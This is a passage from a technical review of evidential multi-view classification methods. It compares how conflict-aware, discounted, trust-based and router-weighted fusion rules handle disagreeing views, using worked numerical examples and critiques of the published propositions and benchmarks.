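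Lu and colleagues object that consistency training methods tend to assume perfectly aligned and equally important views, while some views may carry distinct information. The conflict penalty contains no class label, so it can't distinguish a correct minority view from a wrong one. The dolphin has a conflict score of 0.71 with the captain and 0.63 with the polar bear. Changing the dolphin's opinion to match the other two would remove nearly all the conflict among the three, whereas changing only the captain's would leave the dolphin and the polar bear in conflict. The penalty can therefore pull a correct minority view towards a wrong majority.

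The damage this does depends on the other two parts of the loss, which do contain the label and pull every view towards the correct class. The conflict score also shrinks when either view becomes less certain, so a network can lower the penalty by producing less evidence. This is harmless when a PET network cannot detect a lesion, but the MR network that does detect it can lower the penalty in the same way. A high constant in front of the penalty favours agreement between the views over the distinct information in each.

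### Discounting views that disagree

Bezirganyan and colleagues put the conflict score into the fusion rule itself. Their method, discounted belief fusion, first computes the score c between every pair of views. It then gives each view v a factor η between 0 and 1:

η(v) = the product of [1 − c(v, i)^λ]^(1/λ) over all other views i.

The constant λ controls how strict the rule is. Each view keeps a share η of its belief masses, and the rest moves to its uncertainty mass, which becomes 1 − η + η·u. The last step averages the evidence of all the discounted views at once.

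The two conflicting views from before have a conflict score of 0.86. With λ = 1, each keeps 14% of its belief, and the fused uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.86. If the views agree, the fused uncertainty stays at 0.05. Unlike averaging, this rule can make the fused opinion more uncertain than every input view.

The paper's two formal results, on the halving of weights and the harmonic mean, are both about averaging. It has no theorem about the discount, but the discount's effect follows from the formula. The discount factor is at most 1, so it can't lower a view's uncertainty, and a harmonic mean rises when any of its inputs does. The fused uncertainty is therefore never lower than under plain averaging, and it is higher whenever any two views have a conflict score above zero.

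The size of the increase depends largely on the choice of λ. For the three observers, λ = 1 gives an uncertainty mass of 0.77 and λ = 3 gives 0.19. The stricter setting, λ = 1, also penalises small differences when there are many views. With six views and a conflict score of only 0.1 between each pair, λ = 1 leaves each view 59% of its belief, while λ = 3 leaves more than 99%. Bezirganyan and colleagues suggest choosing λ on a validation set or according to how strict the application needs to be. Readers therefore need to know λ to interpret an uncertainty of 0.77.

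To test whether uncertainty reveals conflict, they replaced one view of each test item with a view from another class. The table gives the AUROC for using uncertainty to tell conflicting items from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. "Adding" means summing the views' evidence, a rule that in subjective logic is only for independent sources.

| Fusion rule | CUB | Caltech101 | Handwritten | PIE | Scene15 |
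|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Adding | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Averaging (all at once) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Discounted, λ = 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Averaging is close to chance at telling conflicting items from clean ones on four of the five datasets, as expected, because its formula ignores disagreement. On PIE, all three older rules tended to give conflicting items less uncertainty than clean ones, which is worse than no signal. Dempster's rule, which ECML was meant to improve on, beat averaging on Caltech101 and Handwritten. The uncertainty it assigns is tiny, but still higher for items whose views conflict than for items whose views agree, which is enough to rank them.

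Discounting separates the two groups perfectly on Caltech101 and not at all on Scene15. Its small lead on CUB is within the variation between runs. Bezirganyan and colleagues trace the failures to the conflict score, which is high only if both views are confident. All the views are quite uncertain on Scene15, as is one of the two on CUB. Suppose two views in a 15-class problem each have 15 units of evidence, with all of the first view's evidence for one class and all of the second's for another. Each view has an uncertainty mass of 0.5, so their conflict score is only 0.125 even though they disagree completely. With λ = 1, discounting raises the fused uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.56.

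The discount needs confident views to work on, so the scale of the evidence matters. Bezirganyan and colleagues replaced ECML's evidence function with an exponential one because the original produced little evidence and high uncertainty in every view. The exponential function didn't separate conflicting items from clean ones by itself.

Unlike discounted belief fusion, CAFE, the method of Wang and colleagues, discounts similar views more heavily because it treats them as repeats. Its factor is 0.16 for the captain and the polar bear and 0.40 for the captain and the dolphin, whereas discounted belief fusion with λ = 1 starts from 0.89 and 0.29 for the same pairs. Which method is better depends on whether the captain and the polar bear judged the route independently. If they did, there is more reason to doubt the dolphin's dissent.

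### A rule from sleep staging

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, criticise averaging because it can raise uncertainty when views agree. Their classifier assigns 30-second recordings of brain activity (EEG) and eye movements (EOG) to one of five sleep stages. If two views support the same stage with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.8, ECML gives a combined uncertainty of 0.436, which is higher than that of the first view alone. They want agreement to lower the uncertainty, and a conflicting view with higher uncertainty to raise it.

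Their conflict measure C adds up the products of the two views' belief masses for the same class, divides by the product of their total belief masses, and subtracts the result from 1. It equals the mass that Dempster's rule would discard, as a share of the mass that both views have committed. The fused uncertainty is then

u = C·[2·u₁·u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂)] + (1 − C)·u₁·u₂

and the belief masses are

b(k) = [u₁·b₂(k) + u₂·b₁(k) + (1 − C)·u₁·u₂·(b₁(k) + b₂(k))] ÷ (u₁ + u₂).

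When C = 0, the rule multiplies the uncertainties, so 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.24. When C = 1, the rule is the same as ECML's. The two conflicting views with uncertainties of 0.05 therefore get 0.05, as under ECML, while two agreeing views with the same uncertainties get 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Disagreement gives a higher uncertainty than agreement, but never higher than ECML's, because the product u₁u₂ is never larger than the harmonic mean.

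Tian and colleagues prove their two principles only at the extremes, as C approaches 0 or 1, and say that continuity or monotonicity extends them to the cases between. In those cases, adding a view raises the uncertainty only if C exceeds a threshold. The threshold is about 0.31 when a view at 0.8 joins one at 0.3, and 0.73 when a newcomer at 0.10 joins the dolphin at 0.05. The captain and the dolphin have a C of 0.90, so their fused uncertainty is 0.060, slightly above the dolphin's own.

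C also measures disagreement poorly when a view spreads its belief over several classes. Two identical opinions that each split their belief equally between two classes have a C of 0.5, even though they agree.

This affects the sleep classifier's design. Eye movements help mainly with recognising REM sleep, so Tian and colleagues have the EOG network distinguish only waking, REM and non-REM, and then divide its non-REM evidence equally among the three non-REM stages, N1, N2 and N3. This lets a view support a group of classes, which would also help the colour-blind observer. Suppose the EEG puts all its belief on N2 and the EOG puts all its belief on non-REM. The two views are compatible, since N2 is a non-REM stage, but C is two thirds. If the EEG's uncertainty is 0.3 and the EOG's is 0.8, the fused uncertainty is 0.37. Agreement has again raised uncertainty above the EEG's own level, which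 was the complaint against ECML.

In one patient's overnight recording, conflict between the views was low during long stretches of waking or REM sleep and rose at the transitions between stages. Tian and colleagues explain that a 30-second segment at a transition often contains features of two stages. Such a segment falls between classes, so uncertainty should rise even though neither view is noisy or misaligned. Their main tests report accuracy and F1 scores, which don't show whether it does. On one of the four sleep datasets, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 88.4% when ECML's rule replaced the new one.

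### Measuring how the support is divided

The uncertainty mass depends only on the number of classes and the total evidence, so it can be low even when the evidence conflicts. *Fuzzy Multimodal Learning for Trusted Cross-modal Retrieval* (2025), on matching items across data types such as images and text, calls this counter-intuitive. *Deep Fuzzy Multi-view Learning for Reliable Classification* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of multi-view classifiers. Its method, FUML, replaces evidence with fuzzy memberships, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly an item belongs to each class and don't have to sum to 1.

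A later version, R-FUML, which Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, works in four steps.

1. Each network scales its raw scores by their overall size and sets negative ones to zero. This gives a membership m(k) for each class.
2. The credibility of a class combines its own membership with the absence of a strong rival: c(k) = ½·[m(k) + 1 − the largest membership of any other class].
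3. The uncertainty u is the average, over all classes, of the binary entropy of c(k). Binary entropy is 0 when c(k) is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 at one half.
4. A view's conflict o is its average distance from the other views, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of memberships. Its fusion weight is proportional to exp[(1 − u)·(1 − o)], and the fused memberships are the weighted average.

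The classifier then applies steps 2 and 3 to the fused memberships. For example, memberships of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give credibilities of (0.85, 0.15, 0.15) and an uncertainty of 0.61.

Two fully confident views that disagree over two classes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each have an uncertainty of 0. Their fused memberships are (0.5, 0.5), which gives an uncertainty of 1. If the views agree, the fused uncertainty stays at 0. With two classes, credibility is a linear function of the memberships and entropy is concave, so the fused uncertainty is at least the weighted average of the views' uncertainties, and exceeds it whenever their credibilities differ. With more classes, this argument fails because of the maximum in step 2. Duan and colleagues explain the fusion weights intuitively but give no proof.

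Much of the improvement comes from measuring uncertainty differently after fusion. ECML's average for the three observers has class probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and their entropy is 0.999 out of a possible 1, so checking the entropy would reveal the doubt without any change to the fusion rule. But entropy is equally high when two confident views conflict and when neither view has any evidence, so telling these cases apart also requires the uncertainty mass. R-FUML can't provide it because step 1 removes the overall scale of the scores. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) produce the same memberships.

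R-FUML also handles conflict in the training data differently from ECML. Duan and colleagues first train the networks until they overfit, then repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate while recording each view's loss on every item. A statistical model divides the views into a low-loss and a high-loss group. They then train new networks from scratch, giving less weight to views in the high-loss group. Because the loss measures error against the true label, a view that is correct but disagrees with the others should keep its full weight, which partly answers the objection to ECML's penalty. However, a clean view that is hard to classify may lose weight. Duan and colleagues suspect this kind of imperfect separation in cases where R-FUML is slightly less accurate than FUML on data with little or no conflict.

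### The three observers under each rule

The table applies every rule to the same three opinions. For R-FUML, the observers' class probabilities serve as memberships. Its uncertainty is an entropy, so it isn't on the same scale as the other rules' uncertainties.

| Rule | Probability of "safe" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Adding evidence | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Averaging, all at once | 0.52 | 0.06 |
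| Sleep-staging rule, depending on order | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Discounted belief fusion, λ = 3 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Discounted belief fusion, λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| R-FUML | 0.60 | 0.97 |

All of the rules return "safe", which is wrong. Discounted belief fusion and R-FUML at least attach a clear warning, but the sleep-staging rule doesn't. Its fused opinion is less uncertain than any single observer's because the agreement between the captain and the polar bear outweighs the dolphin's dissent.

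Discounting by conflict also moves the answer in the wrong direction. Plain averaging had left a near tie, but with λ = 1 the polar bear keeps 33% of its belief, the captain 26% and the dolphin 11%, because the dolphin disagrees with both others. R-FUML discounts less sharply, since its exponential prevents any view from counting more than about 2.7 times as much as another. But it also gives the dolphin less weight than the captain, even though the captain is less certain by either measure.

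With only two views, both methods apply the same conflict penalty to each. This suits the colour-blind example, where nothing in the reports shows which one to believe. With three or more views, the outvoted view gets the largest penalty. Duan and colleagues explain their weights by assuming that a clean view conflicts less with the rest than a misaligned one does. Their test data favour this assumption because all but two views of each affected item are misaligned, so a correct view normally has at least one other that agrees with it. In the dolphin example, no other view agrees with the correct one.

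## How does trust discounting work, and where does the trust come from?

The observers' past record could be a reason to believe the animal is a dolphin. Trust discounting uses such knowledge by assigning each view a degree of trust and reducing the view's belief masses accordingly before fusion. The arithmetic dates from the 1970s. Lu and colleagues add a second network beside each view's classifier to estimate the trust for each item.

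### From discount rates to trust opinions

Glenn Shafer described discounting in his 1976 book on the theory of evidence. An analyst who suspects that a source is unreliable picks a discount rate, say 0.3. The analyst then takes that share of every mass the source has assigned and moves it to the set of all classes, which favours none of them. At a rate of 1, the source has no influence. The analyst has to know the rate beforehand.

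TMC takes its opinions from Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which also treats trust as an opinion, with masses for trust, distrust and uncertainty. These masses can be calculated from a source's track record. If a source was right 8 times and wrong 2 times, and there are two possible outcomes, S is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 and the masses are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The degree of trust p is the trust mass plus half the uncertainty mass, or 0.75. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh used this probability for discounting in 2012, with one value for each source, while Lu and colleagues compute a new value for each item.

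The discount itself works as in discounted belief fusion, with the degree of trust p in place of the factor η. Each belief mass b(k) becomes p·b(k), and the uncertainty mass becomes

u′ = 1 − p + p·u.

The same operation on evidence is

e′(k) = [p·u ÷ (1 − p + p·u)]·e(k).

Discounting shrinks the evidence for every class by the same factor, so the view still favours the same class, but a confident view keeps a smaller share of its evidence. At a trust of p = 0.95, a view with an uncertainty mass of 0.5 keeps 90% of its evidence, while one with 0.05 keeps only 49%. This is because the discounted uncertainty mass u′ can't fall below 1 − p, which limits the total discounted evidence to K·p ÷ (1 − p) for K classes. With two classes and a trust of 0.25, the limit is two thirds of a unit, even if an overconfident network produced a million units.

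The calculation uses only p, so it ignores how uncertain the trust itself is. For example, a source with no record and a source that was right 50 times and wrong 50 times both have a p of 0.5.

### The three observers with trust added

Lu and colleagues assign a trust opinion to each observer, as if each had made 18 earlier judgements and the captain had got 12 right, the dolphin all 18 and the polar bear 4.

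| Observer | Degree of trust | Belief: safe | Belief: unsafe | Uncertainty mass | Evidence left (safe, unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 | (2.7, 0.2) |
| Dolphin | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.10 | (1.0, 17.5) |
| Polar bear | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.76 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| Fused by Dempster's rule | – | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.07 | (6.6, 20.5) |

The classifier now correctly returns "unsafe". The uncertainty mass is about thirty times what Dempster's rule gave without discounting. (Lu and colleagues print 0.22, 0.70 and 0.08 for the fused opinion, probably because of rounding along the way.)

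The trust values in this example are made up, so it shows what correct trust achieves, but not that a network can learn it. The result also depends on how much the values differ. If all three observers are trusted equally, the answer is "safe" at any level of trust. If the captain and the polar bear keep their values, "unsafe" wins only when the dolphin's trust is above about 0.69. A trust network could therefore rank the dolphin first, at 0.68, and the classifier would still get the answer wrong.

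Trust discounting can weaken an opinion but can't reverse it. If the polar bear really is wrong three times out of four and there are only two classes, its report of "safe" is a good reason to believe "unsafe", yet its discounted opinion still gives "safe" a probability of 0.57. If the three degrees of trust are the chances that three independent observers are right, and both classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.97, whereas trust discounting gives 0.74. The difference matters less with many classes, because knowing that a view is wrong then does little to identify the right class.

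### How TF trains its two sets of networks

TF keeps TMC's view classifiers and Dempster's rule. It also gives each view a trust network (Lu and colleagues call it a referral network), which receives that view's features and the classifier's opinion. The trust network outputs two numbers, the evidence that the opinion is correct and the evidence that it is incorrect, and p is calculated from them as it would be from a track record. ETF does the same with the pseudo-view included.

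The trust network's bilinear layer multiplies every feature by every entry of the opinion, so the network can learn that a classifier is unreliable about one class, or only under certain conditions. For the colour-blind observer, it could learn to assign high trust to reports of black and white balls and low trust to reports of red and green ones. A single degree of trust for that observer couldn't make that distinction. But each trust network receives input only from its own view, so it can't compare that view's opinion with those from other views.

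Training has four stages:

1. In the warm-up, Lu and colleagues train only the trust networks, for one pass through the data. The target is 1 if the classifier's top class is correct and 0 if it isn't, softened to 0.95 and 0.05.
2. They train the view classifiers, first on each view's own errors and then on the errors of the discounted and fused opinion.
3. They train the trust networks on the errors of the fused opinion and leave the classifiers unchanged.
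4. They repeat the second stage.

Only the warm-up trains p directly as a probability of being correct. In the third stage, training adjusts p to improve the fused opinion. This usually raises p for a correct view and lowers it for a wrong one, but the size of the change depends on the other views. If two strong views already determine an item's classification, misplaced trust in a third hardly affects the loss, so training does little to correct it. As a result, p may be a useful weight without being an accurate probability.

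The warm-up also comes oddly early. In the published algorithm, it starts after the classifiers are initialised but before their first update. An untrained classifier with 15 scene categories is right about once in 15 tries, so the trust networks would mostly learn to expect errors, and those errors have little to do with the ones the classifier makes after training. General distrust may still be a better starting point than the random trust values that the warm-up was meant to replace. In tests with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 warm-up passes, some warm-up generally gave better accuracy than none. The exact targets hardly mattered on Scene15, where ETF's accuracy varied by about 0.1 points across five settings, from no softening to targets of 0.8 and 0.2. Lu and colleagues list the warm-up loss as a limitation.

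### What the trust networks can learn from the training data

All four stages use the same training set, and Lu and colleagues don't describe holding any of it out for learning trust. By the third stage, the classifiers have already been fitted to the items on which the trust networks evaluate them, which matters most when the fit is good.

Suppose one view's classifier correctly labels 99% of the 1,600 training digits in Handwritten. The trust network then has only 16 errors to learn from, and it could be right almost every time by outputting a value close to 1 for every digit. The classifier will probably err more often on new digits, but the trust network has hardly learned to recognise those errors. When all trust values are near 1, TF behaves much like TMC.

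The trust networks aren't small, either. CUB has 1,024 image features, and an opinion over its 10 classes has 11 entries. If the features enter the bilinear layer directly, the layer has 1,024 × 11 × 2 = 22,528 weights, for a training set of 480 birds. Lu and colleagues attribute TF's and ETF's weaker uncertainty scores on CUB to the small number of training items, but a shortage of errors to learn from would have the same effect.

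The problem is probably milder on Scene15. Its three views have only 20, 59 and 40 features, and even the classifier for the best view makes many errors on new images, so the classifiers are likely to make many errors on the training data too. Good results on Scene15 therefore don't show that trust can be learned when the classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly.

A standard remedy is to train each classifier on four fifths of the training items, record its errors on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every item has been held out once. The trust networks would then learn from errors on items outside the classifiers' training data, but the classifiers would have to be trained five more times. TF is already slow to train, taking 229 seconds on Scene15 against 73 for TMC, although the two took equally long to classify the test images.

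### How far the two propositions reach

Lu and colleagues support TF with two propositions. The first is that discounting maximises the fused belief in the correct class if at least one view predicts that class. The proof assumes that training succeeds, so that trust approaches 1 for every view that is right and 0 for every view that is wrong. The wrong views then have an uncertainty mass of 1, so they don't affect the result of Dempster's rule. The remaining views all rank the correct class first, and so does the fused opinion.

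This shows that perfect trust helps, but it is still an open question whether a network can learn such trust from data. The observers meet the stated condition because the dolphin is right, but the answer is still wrong if the dolphin's trust is 0.68.

"Maximises" is too strong even for perfect trust, because the proof only compares the correct class with the other classes and doesn't compare different sets of trust values. In an example with three classes, A, B and C, A is correct and two views each have an uncertainty mass of 0.15. The first view assigns a belief of 0.45 to A and 0.40 to B. The second assigns 0.45 to C and 0.40 to A. The second view's top class is wrong, so perfect trust removes that view and leaves a belief of 0.45 in A. If both views keep full trust, Dempster's rule gives A a belief of 0.67, because A is the only class that both views support.

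If we swap the first view's two numbers, so that B leads with 0.45, both views are wrong. Dempster's rule still returns A, with a belief of 0.64, whereas perfect trust discards both views and leaves nothing to choose between the classes. The label "correct" or "incorrect" ignores everything a view knows about its second choice. (When the views hold no useful information about the correct class, discarding them all is the right outcome, though the proposition doesn't cover that case.)

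The second proposition is that, for conflicting views, the fused uncertainty is higher with discounting than without it. This is true, and easy to see from the evidence form. Discounting can only reduce a view's evidence, so the fused evidence falls and the uncertainty mass rises. (If every trust value is exactly 1, nothing changes.)

But the argument never uses the conflict, or the correctness of the trust. Discounting raises the uncertainty for agreeing views as well, and it does so even if the trust values are random. Take two views of a two-class item with 38 units of evidence each, all for one class, and a trust of 0.95 in both:

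| Views | Uncertainty without discounting | Uncertainty with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Conflict | 0.026 | 0.051 |

Discounting roughly doubles the uncertainty when the views conflict and nearly quadruples it when they agree. Xu and colleagues wanted the uncertainty to rise when a conflicting view joins, but the conflicting pair ends up at 0.051, barely above the 0.05 that each view started with, even though at least one of the two must be wrong.

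TF still combines the discounted opinions with Dempster's rule, so the result is never more uncertain than the least uncertain of them. If even one confident view keeps high trust, the fused uncertainty stays low, so TF can give a clear warning only when every confident view has low trust.

More uncertainty isn't always an improvement, either. Lu and colleagues show a CUB item that ETMC got wrong and ETF got right, but ETF's uncertainty remained fairly high. Someone who checks the most uncertain answers first would spend time on this correct one.

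### Most of the gain on Scene15 comes from the training schedule

To measure what discounting contributes, Lu and colleagues removed it from TF and ETF on Scene15 and kept the rest of the staged training. They averaged accuracy over ten runs:

| Version | TMC or ETMC | Staged training, no discounting | Staged training with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pseudo-view | 73.99% | 76.82% | 77.83% (TF) |
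| With pseudo-view | 78.41% | 81.06% | 82.01% (ETF) |

TF leads TMC by 3.84 points, of which discounting accounts for 1.01. ETF leads ETMC by 3.60 points, of which discounting accounts for 0.95. In both cases, nearly three quarters of the lead comes from the change in training.

One percentage point is about nine of the 897 test images. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 points for TF and 0.2 for ETF, so the effect of discounting is probably real on this dataset. However, Lu and colleagues made this comparison only on Scene15, where trust should be relatively easy to learn.

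It isn't clear which part of the schedule helps. Lu and colleagues write that they switched off the stages related to discounting, including the warm-up and the step that trains the classifiers on the fused opinion. If this is meant literally, each view's classifier learns only from its own errors, and fusion first happens at test time. TMC trains on the individual and fused errors together. Perhaps the classifiers do better when they learn separately, or perhaps they benefit from the extra updates. Training TMC for the same number of updates would help distinguish these explanations.

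Lu and colleagues also argue that discounting improves the view classifiers themselves, because a discounted view receives larger gradients (the signals used to update a network) from the fused loss. This can't hold for every degree of trust. At a trust of zero, a view has no effect on the fused opinion and receives no gradient from it, so it learns only from its own errors. At moderate trust, the fused loss is larger but the view has less influence on it, so the gradient could be larger or smaller than it would be without discounting.

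The experiments evaluate the fused answers and the agreement between views, but they don't test whether the trust values are accurate. A direct test would collect all the opinions with trust near 0.9 and count how many are correct. Without that test, a one-point gain in accuracy could come from accurate trust values or from weights that happen to help.

### Discount factors for missing views

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion*, learn discounts for a different problem. Some items lack a view, for instance because two patients with the same condition had different examinations. Their method, EDP-MVC, first fills in the missing view. During training, it uses the average of that view over the item's class. At test time the class is unknown, so the method finds the class whose averages are closest to the available views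 and uses that class's average for the missing view.

An inserted average looks like a typical member of its class, so a network may well be confident about it. Huang and colleagues warn that such views can contradict the others with low uncertainty. Like the repeated polar bears, the inserted view also adds no new information about the patient at test time, because it is a guess based on the other views.

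EDP-MVC gives each view a discount factor γ and learns these factors along with the networks. Huang and colleagues state the fused evidence for two views as

e(k) = γ₁·e₁(k) + γ₂·e₂(k).

Their formula for the fused opinion doesn't match this. It multiplies each view's belief masses by γ within ECML's averaging rule but leaves the uncertainty mass unchanged. For the captain and the dolphin with both factors at 0.5, the fused masses sum to 0.53 instead of 1. Shafer's discounting would move the missing mass to uncertainty. The evidence formula avoids the problem because the masses of an opinion calculated from evidence always sum to 1, and the opinion becomes more uncertain as the factors shrink.

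Huang and colleagues argue for discounting with an example of five opinions over classes A, B and C. Three strongly favour A, then one favours B and one favours C. Their table shows Dempster's rule ending with the most belief in C, at 0.39, but the rule doesn't produce this result. Multiplying the factors for the five opinions, in any order, gives 0.89 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.02 for C. The rule follows the majority here, but its uncertainty mass is only 0.0002 although two of the five opinions favoured other classes, and that should worry a user.

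To test the discounts, Huang and colleagues added views that consisted entirely of zeros, ones or random noise. The following accuracies are for YaleB, a set of 650 face photographs in ten classes:

| Share of views missing | Without discount factors | With discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 93.1% | 97.7% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 96.2% |
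| 50% | 85.4% | 90.0% |

The discount factors help, although the largest gap, 6.9 points at 40% missing, amounts to only about nine photographs if the test set holds a fifth of the images. The test also suits the method, because a view that is pure noise for every item should get a low weight on every item, and one learned number per view can provide that.

On YaleB without the added noise, EDP-MVC had no such advantage. With half the views missing, it scored 94.6%, while UIMC, an earlier method that fuses by Dempster's rule, scored 97.7%. Filling in each missing view with that view's overall mean gave 96.2%. On ROSMAP, a dataset of Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls, EDP-MVC scored 72.4% at the same missing rate and UIMC scored 71.4%.

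The trust factors in EDP-MVC are fixed once training ends, although Huang and colleagues describe their fusion as dynamic. TF can assign a view high trust for one item and low trust for the next, whereas EDP-MVC applies the same factor to one patient's real PET scan and to the average inserted for another patient who never had one. Because the method fills in the missing views itself, it could at least learn two factors per view, one for measured data and one for inserted averages.

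## Can one view's confidence be compared with another's?

TF and EDP-MVC reduce a view's evidence before fusion, but neither converts it to a scale shared across views. The fusion rules then add, average or multiply numbers from different networks. That makes sense only if ten units of evidence from a camera mean as much as ten from a lidar. In *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, Yilin Zhang and colleagues argue that nothing in training ensures this.

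### Why evidence has no common scale

The training loss keeps falling as a network gives the correct class more evidence, so there is no target amount. If a two-class network places all its evidence e on the correct class, the loss ψ(S) − ψ(α) is exactly 1 ÷ (e + 1), which is 0.1 for 9 units of evidence and 0.01 for 99. TMC's penalty acts only on the wrong classes, so it doesn't limit evidence for the correct class either. The amount of evidence a network produces therefore depends partly on incidental things, such as its architecture and how long it trains.

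TMC and ECML also train on the fused answer. The loss on that answer rises when one view's wrong evidence outweighs the evidence from the correct views, which puts some pressure on the networks to adjust to one another. But once the classifiers fit the training items almost perfectly, few such mistakes remain to learn from.

The dolphin's report shows what a change of scale does. In every row of this table, it favours "unsafe" by 18 to 1:

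| Multiplier | Evidence (safe, unsafe) | Probability of "unsafe" | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2, 3.6) | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 1 | (2, 36) | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 10 | (20, 360) | 0.95 | 0.005 |

If a view's evidence is t times a fixed pattern whose entries sum to R, its uncertainty mass is K ÷ (K + t·R). The uncertainty mass falls as t grows, while the ranking of the classes stays the same.

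The multiplier can also decide the fused answer. Averaging the three observers' evidence gave a narrow "safe", but multiplying the dolphin's evidence by anything above 1.12 changes the answer to "unsafe". Here the change happens to correct the answer. A similar increase for the polar bear would strengthen the wrong answer, and the fused opinion would not show that a difference in units was the cause.

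To check that this can happen in a real network, Yilin Zhang and colleagues changed only the depth of one branch (the network for one view) and kept the input features the same. The strength of that branch's evidence and its uncertainty both changed markedly. They also plotted the uncertainties of trained TMC and ECML classifiers on four datasets and found that the distributions differed a lot between views. Weaker views should be more uncertain, so this difference alone is not a fault. The problem is that opinions with the same uncertainty had clearly different accuracy depending on which view they came from.

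Liu, Chen and Yue also noted in *Enhancing multiview classification reliability with adaptive rejection* (2025) that uncertainty levels vary between views even within one dataset. *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* (2025) adds that these levels depend on how far training has optimised each model.

The scale of the evidence can also differ between classes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior*, found that networks tend to assign extra evidence to classes with many training items. This is harder to correct than a difference in scale between views, because it can change a view's ranking of the classes, and dividing all the view's evidence by one constant wouldn't restore the ranking.

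### What a view's own statistics leave out

If each view's confidence were only scaled by its own constant factor, one could estimate that factor on held-out data and divide by it. Yilin Zhang and colleagues argue, with a supporting theorem, that this correction isn't enough because the best weights for an item may depend on how its views relate to each other.

Let w* be the weights that would minimise the fused loss on a given item, and let s be the statistics available to a weighting rule, such as each view's evidence and uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the weights. This means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount μ > 0, so moving away from w* always costs something. Then the average extra loss of any rule based on s is at least

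(μ ÷ 2) × the average variance of w* among items with the same s.

The proof has two steps. First, strong convexity makes the extra loss at least μ/2 times the squared distance from w*. Second, a rule that has only s minimizes the average squared distance by using the mean of w* over all items with that s, and the remaining error is the variance of w* among those items.

Suppose, for example, that two views produce the same statistics on every item, but one view should get all the weight on half the items and the other should get all the weight on the rest. The best available rule splits the weight equally. The variance of the correct weights, summed over the two views, is 0.5, so the rule loses at least μ ÷ 4 on average.

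The assumption is strong, and TMUR's training loss often violates it. TMUR combines evidence as a weighted sum, so its fused loss on an item depends on the weights only through the fused evidence for the correct class and the fused total. With four or more sources of evidence, one can always shift weight among them without changing either quantity. The loss is then flat in that direction, so μ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any loss. TMUR has one more source than there are views, so this applies to every dataset with three or more views, which is 11 of the paper's 14.

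The basic argument still holds without convexity. If two items have the same statistics and no single set of weights is best for both, any rule based only on those statistics must do worse than the best on at least one of them. But the formula for how much worse no longer applies.

The theorem also doesn't prove that a network with access to all the views will do better. Its bound applies to such a network too if we replace s with the information the network receives. The bound may be smaller, since more information usually leaves less variance, but the network still has to learn good weights from the training data. As acknowledged in the appendix, the result doesn't guarantee this.

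The theorem has limited implications for TF because TF's trust networks use the views' features as well as evidence and uncertainty. If the camera image shows mud on the lens, the camera's trust network can learn to lower trust in the camera without data from the lidar. But because each trust network receives only its own view, it can't learn to trust the dolphin more when the captain's view is foggy, and it can't detect a misaligned view.

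TF therefore has the kind of blind spot that the theorem describes, but the theorem's bound doesn't apply to it directly. TF discounts opinions and multiplies them using Dempster's rule, whereas the theorem concerns weights that sum to one. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often the missing relations matter in practice. Zou and Wei raise a related objection in *CoRiM*. They say that weights based on a single number, such as loss or confidence, can't fully capture the risk from inconsistency between views. Their method chooses the weights for each item by minimising a measure of that risk.

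### How TMUR sets the weights

TMUR separates the networks that produce evidence from the one that sets the weights. It classifies an item as follows:

1. A separate layer for each view converts its features to a common length, and a normalisation step gives them a standard mean and spread.
2. A small network for each view, called a private expert, turns that view's features into evidence. One more network, the collaborative expert, does the same with the features of all views joined together, much like the pseudo-view in ETMC.
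3. A router receives the features of all views, after an attention layer has let each view's features draw on the others. It outputs one weight per expert, and a softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one.
4. The fused evidence is the weighted sum of the experts' evidence, and the class probabilities and uncertainty mass follow from it in the usual way.

The main training loss is on the fused answer. A smaller loss, weighted at 0.3, trains each expert to classify by itself. Another term penalises the router if its average weights concentrate too much on a few experts, and the last term discourages the private experts from learning similar features.

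Without the collaborative expert, equal weights for the three observers give the near tie from before. If the captain and the polar bear split the remaining weight equally, the answer becomes "unsafe" when the dolphin has only 0.36 of the total. When the dolphin has 0.6, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.68 and the uncertainty mass is 0.06.

TMUR still uses raw evidence in its weighted sum, so it doesn't remove the scale problem entirely. If the polar bear's network produced ten times as much evidence, the same weights would give the answer "safe". The router may learn to compensate by giving that expert a smaller weight, since it trains together with the experts. But its weights would then combine a correction for scale with an estimate of reliability, so they wouldn't measure trust alone.

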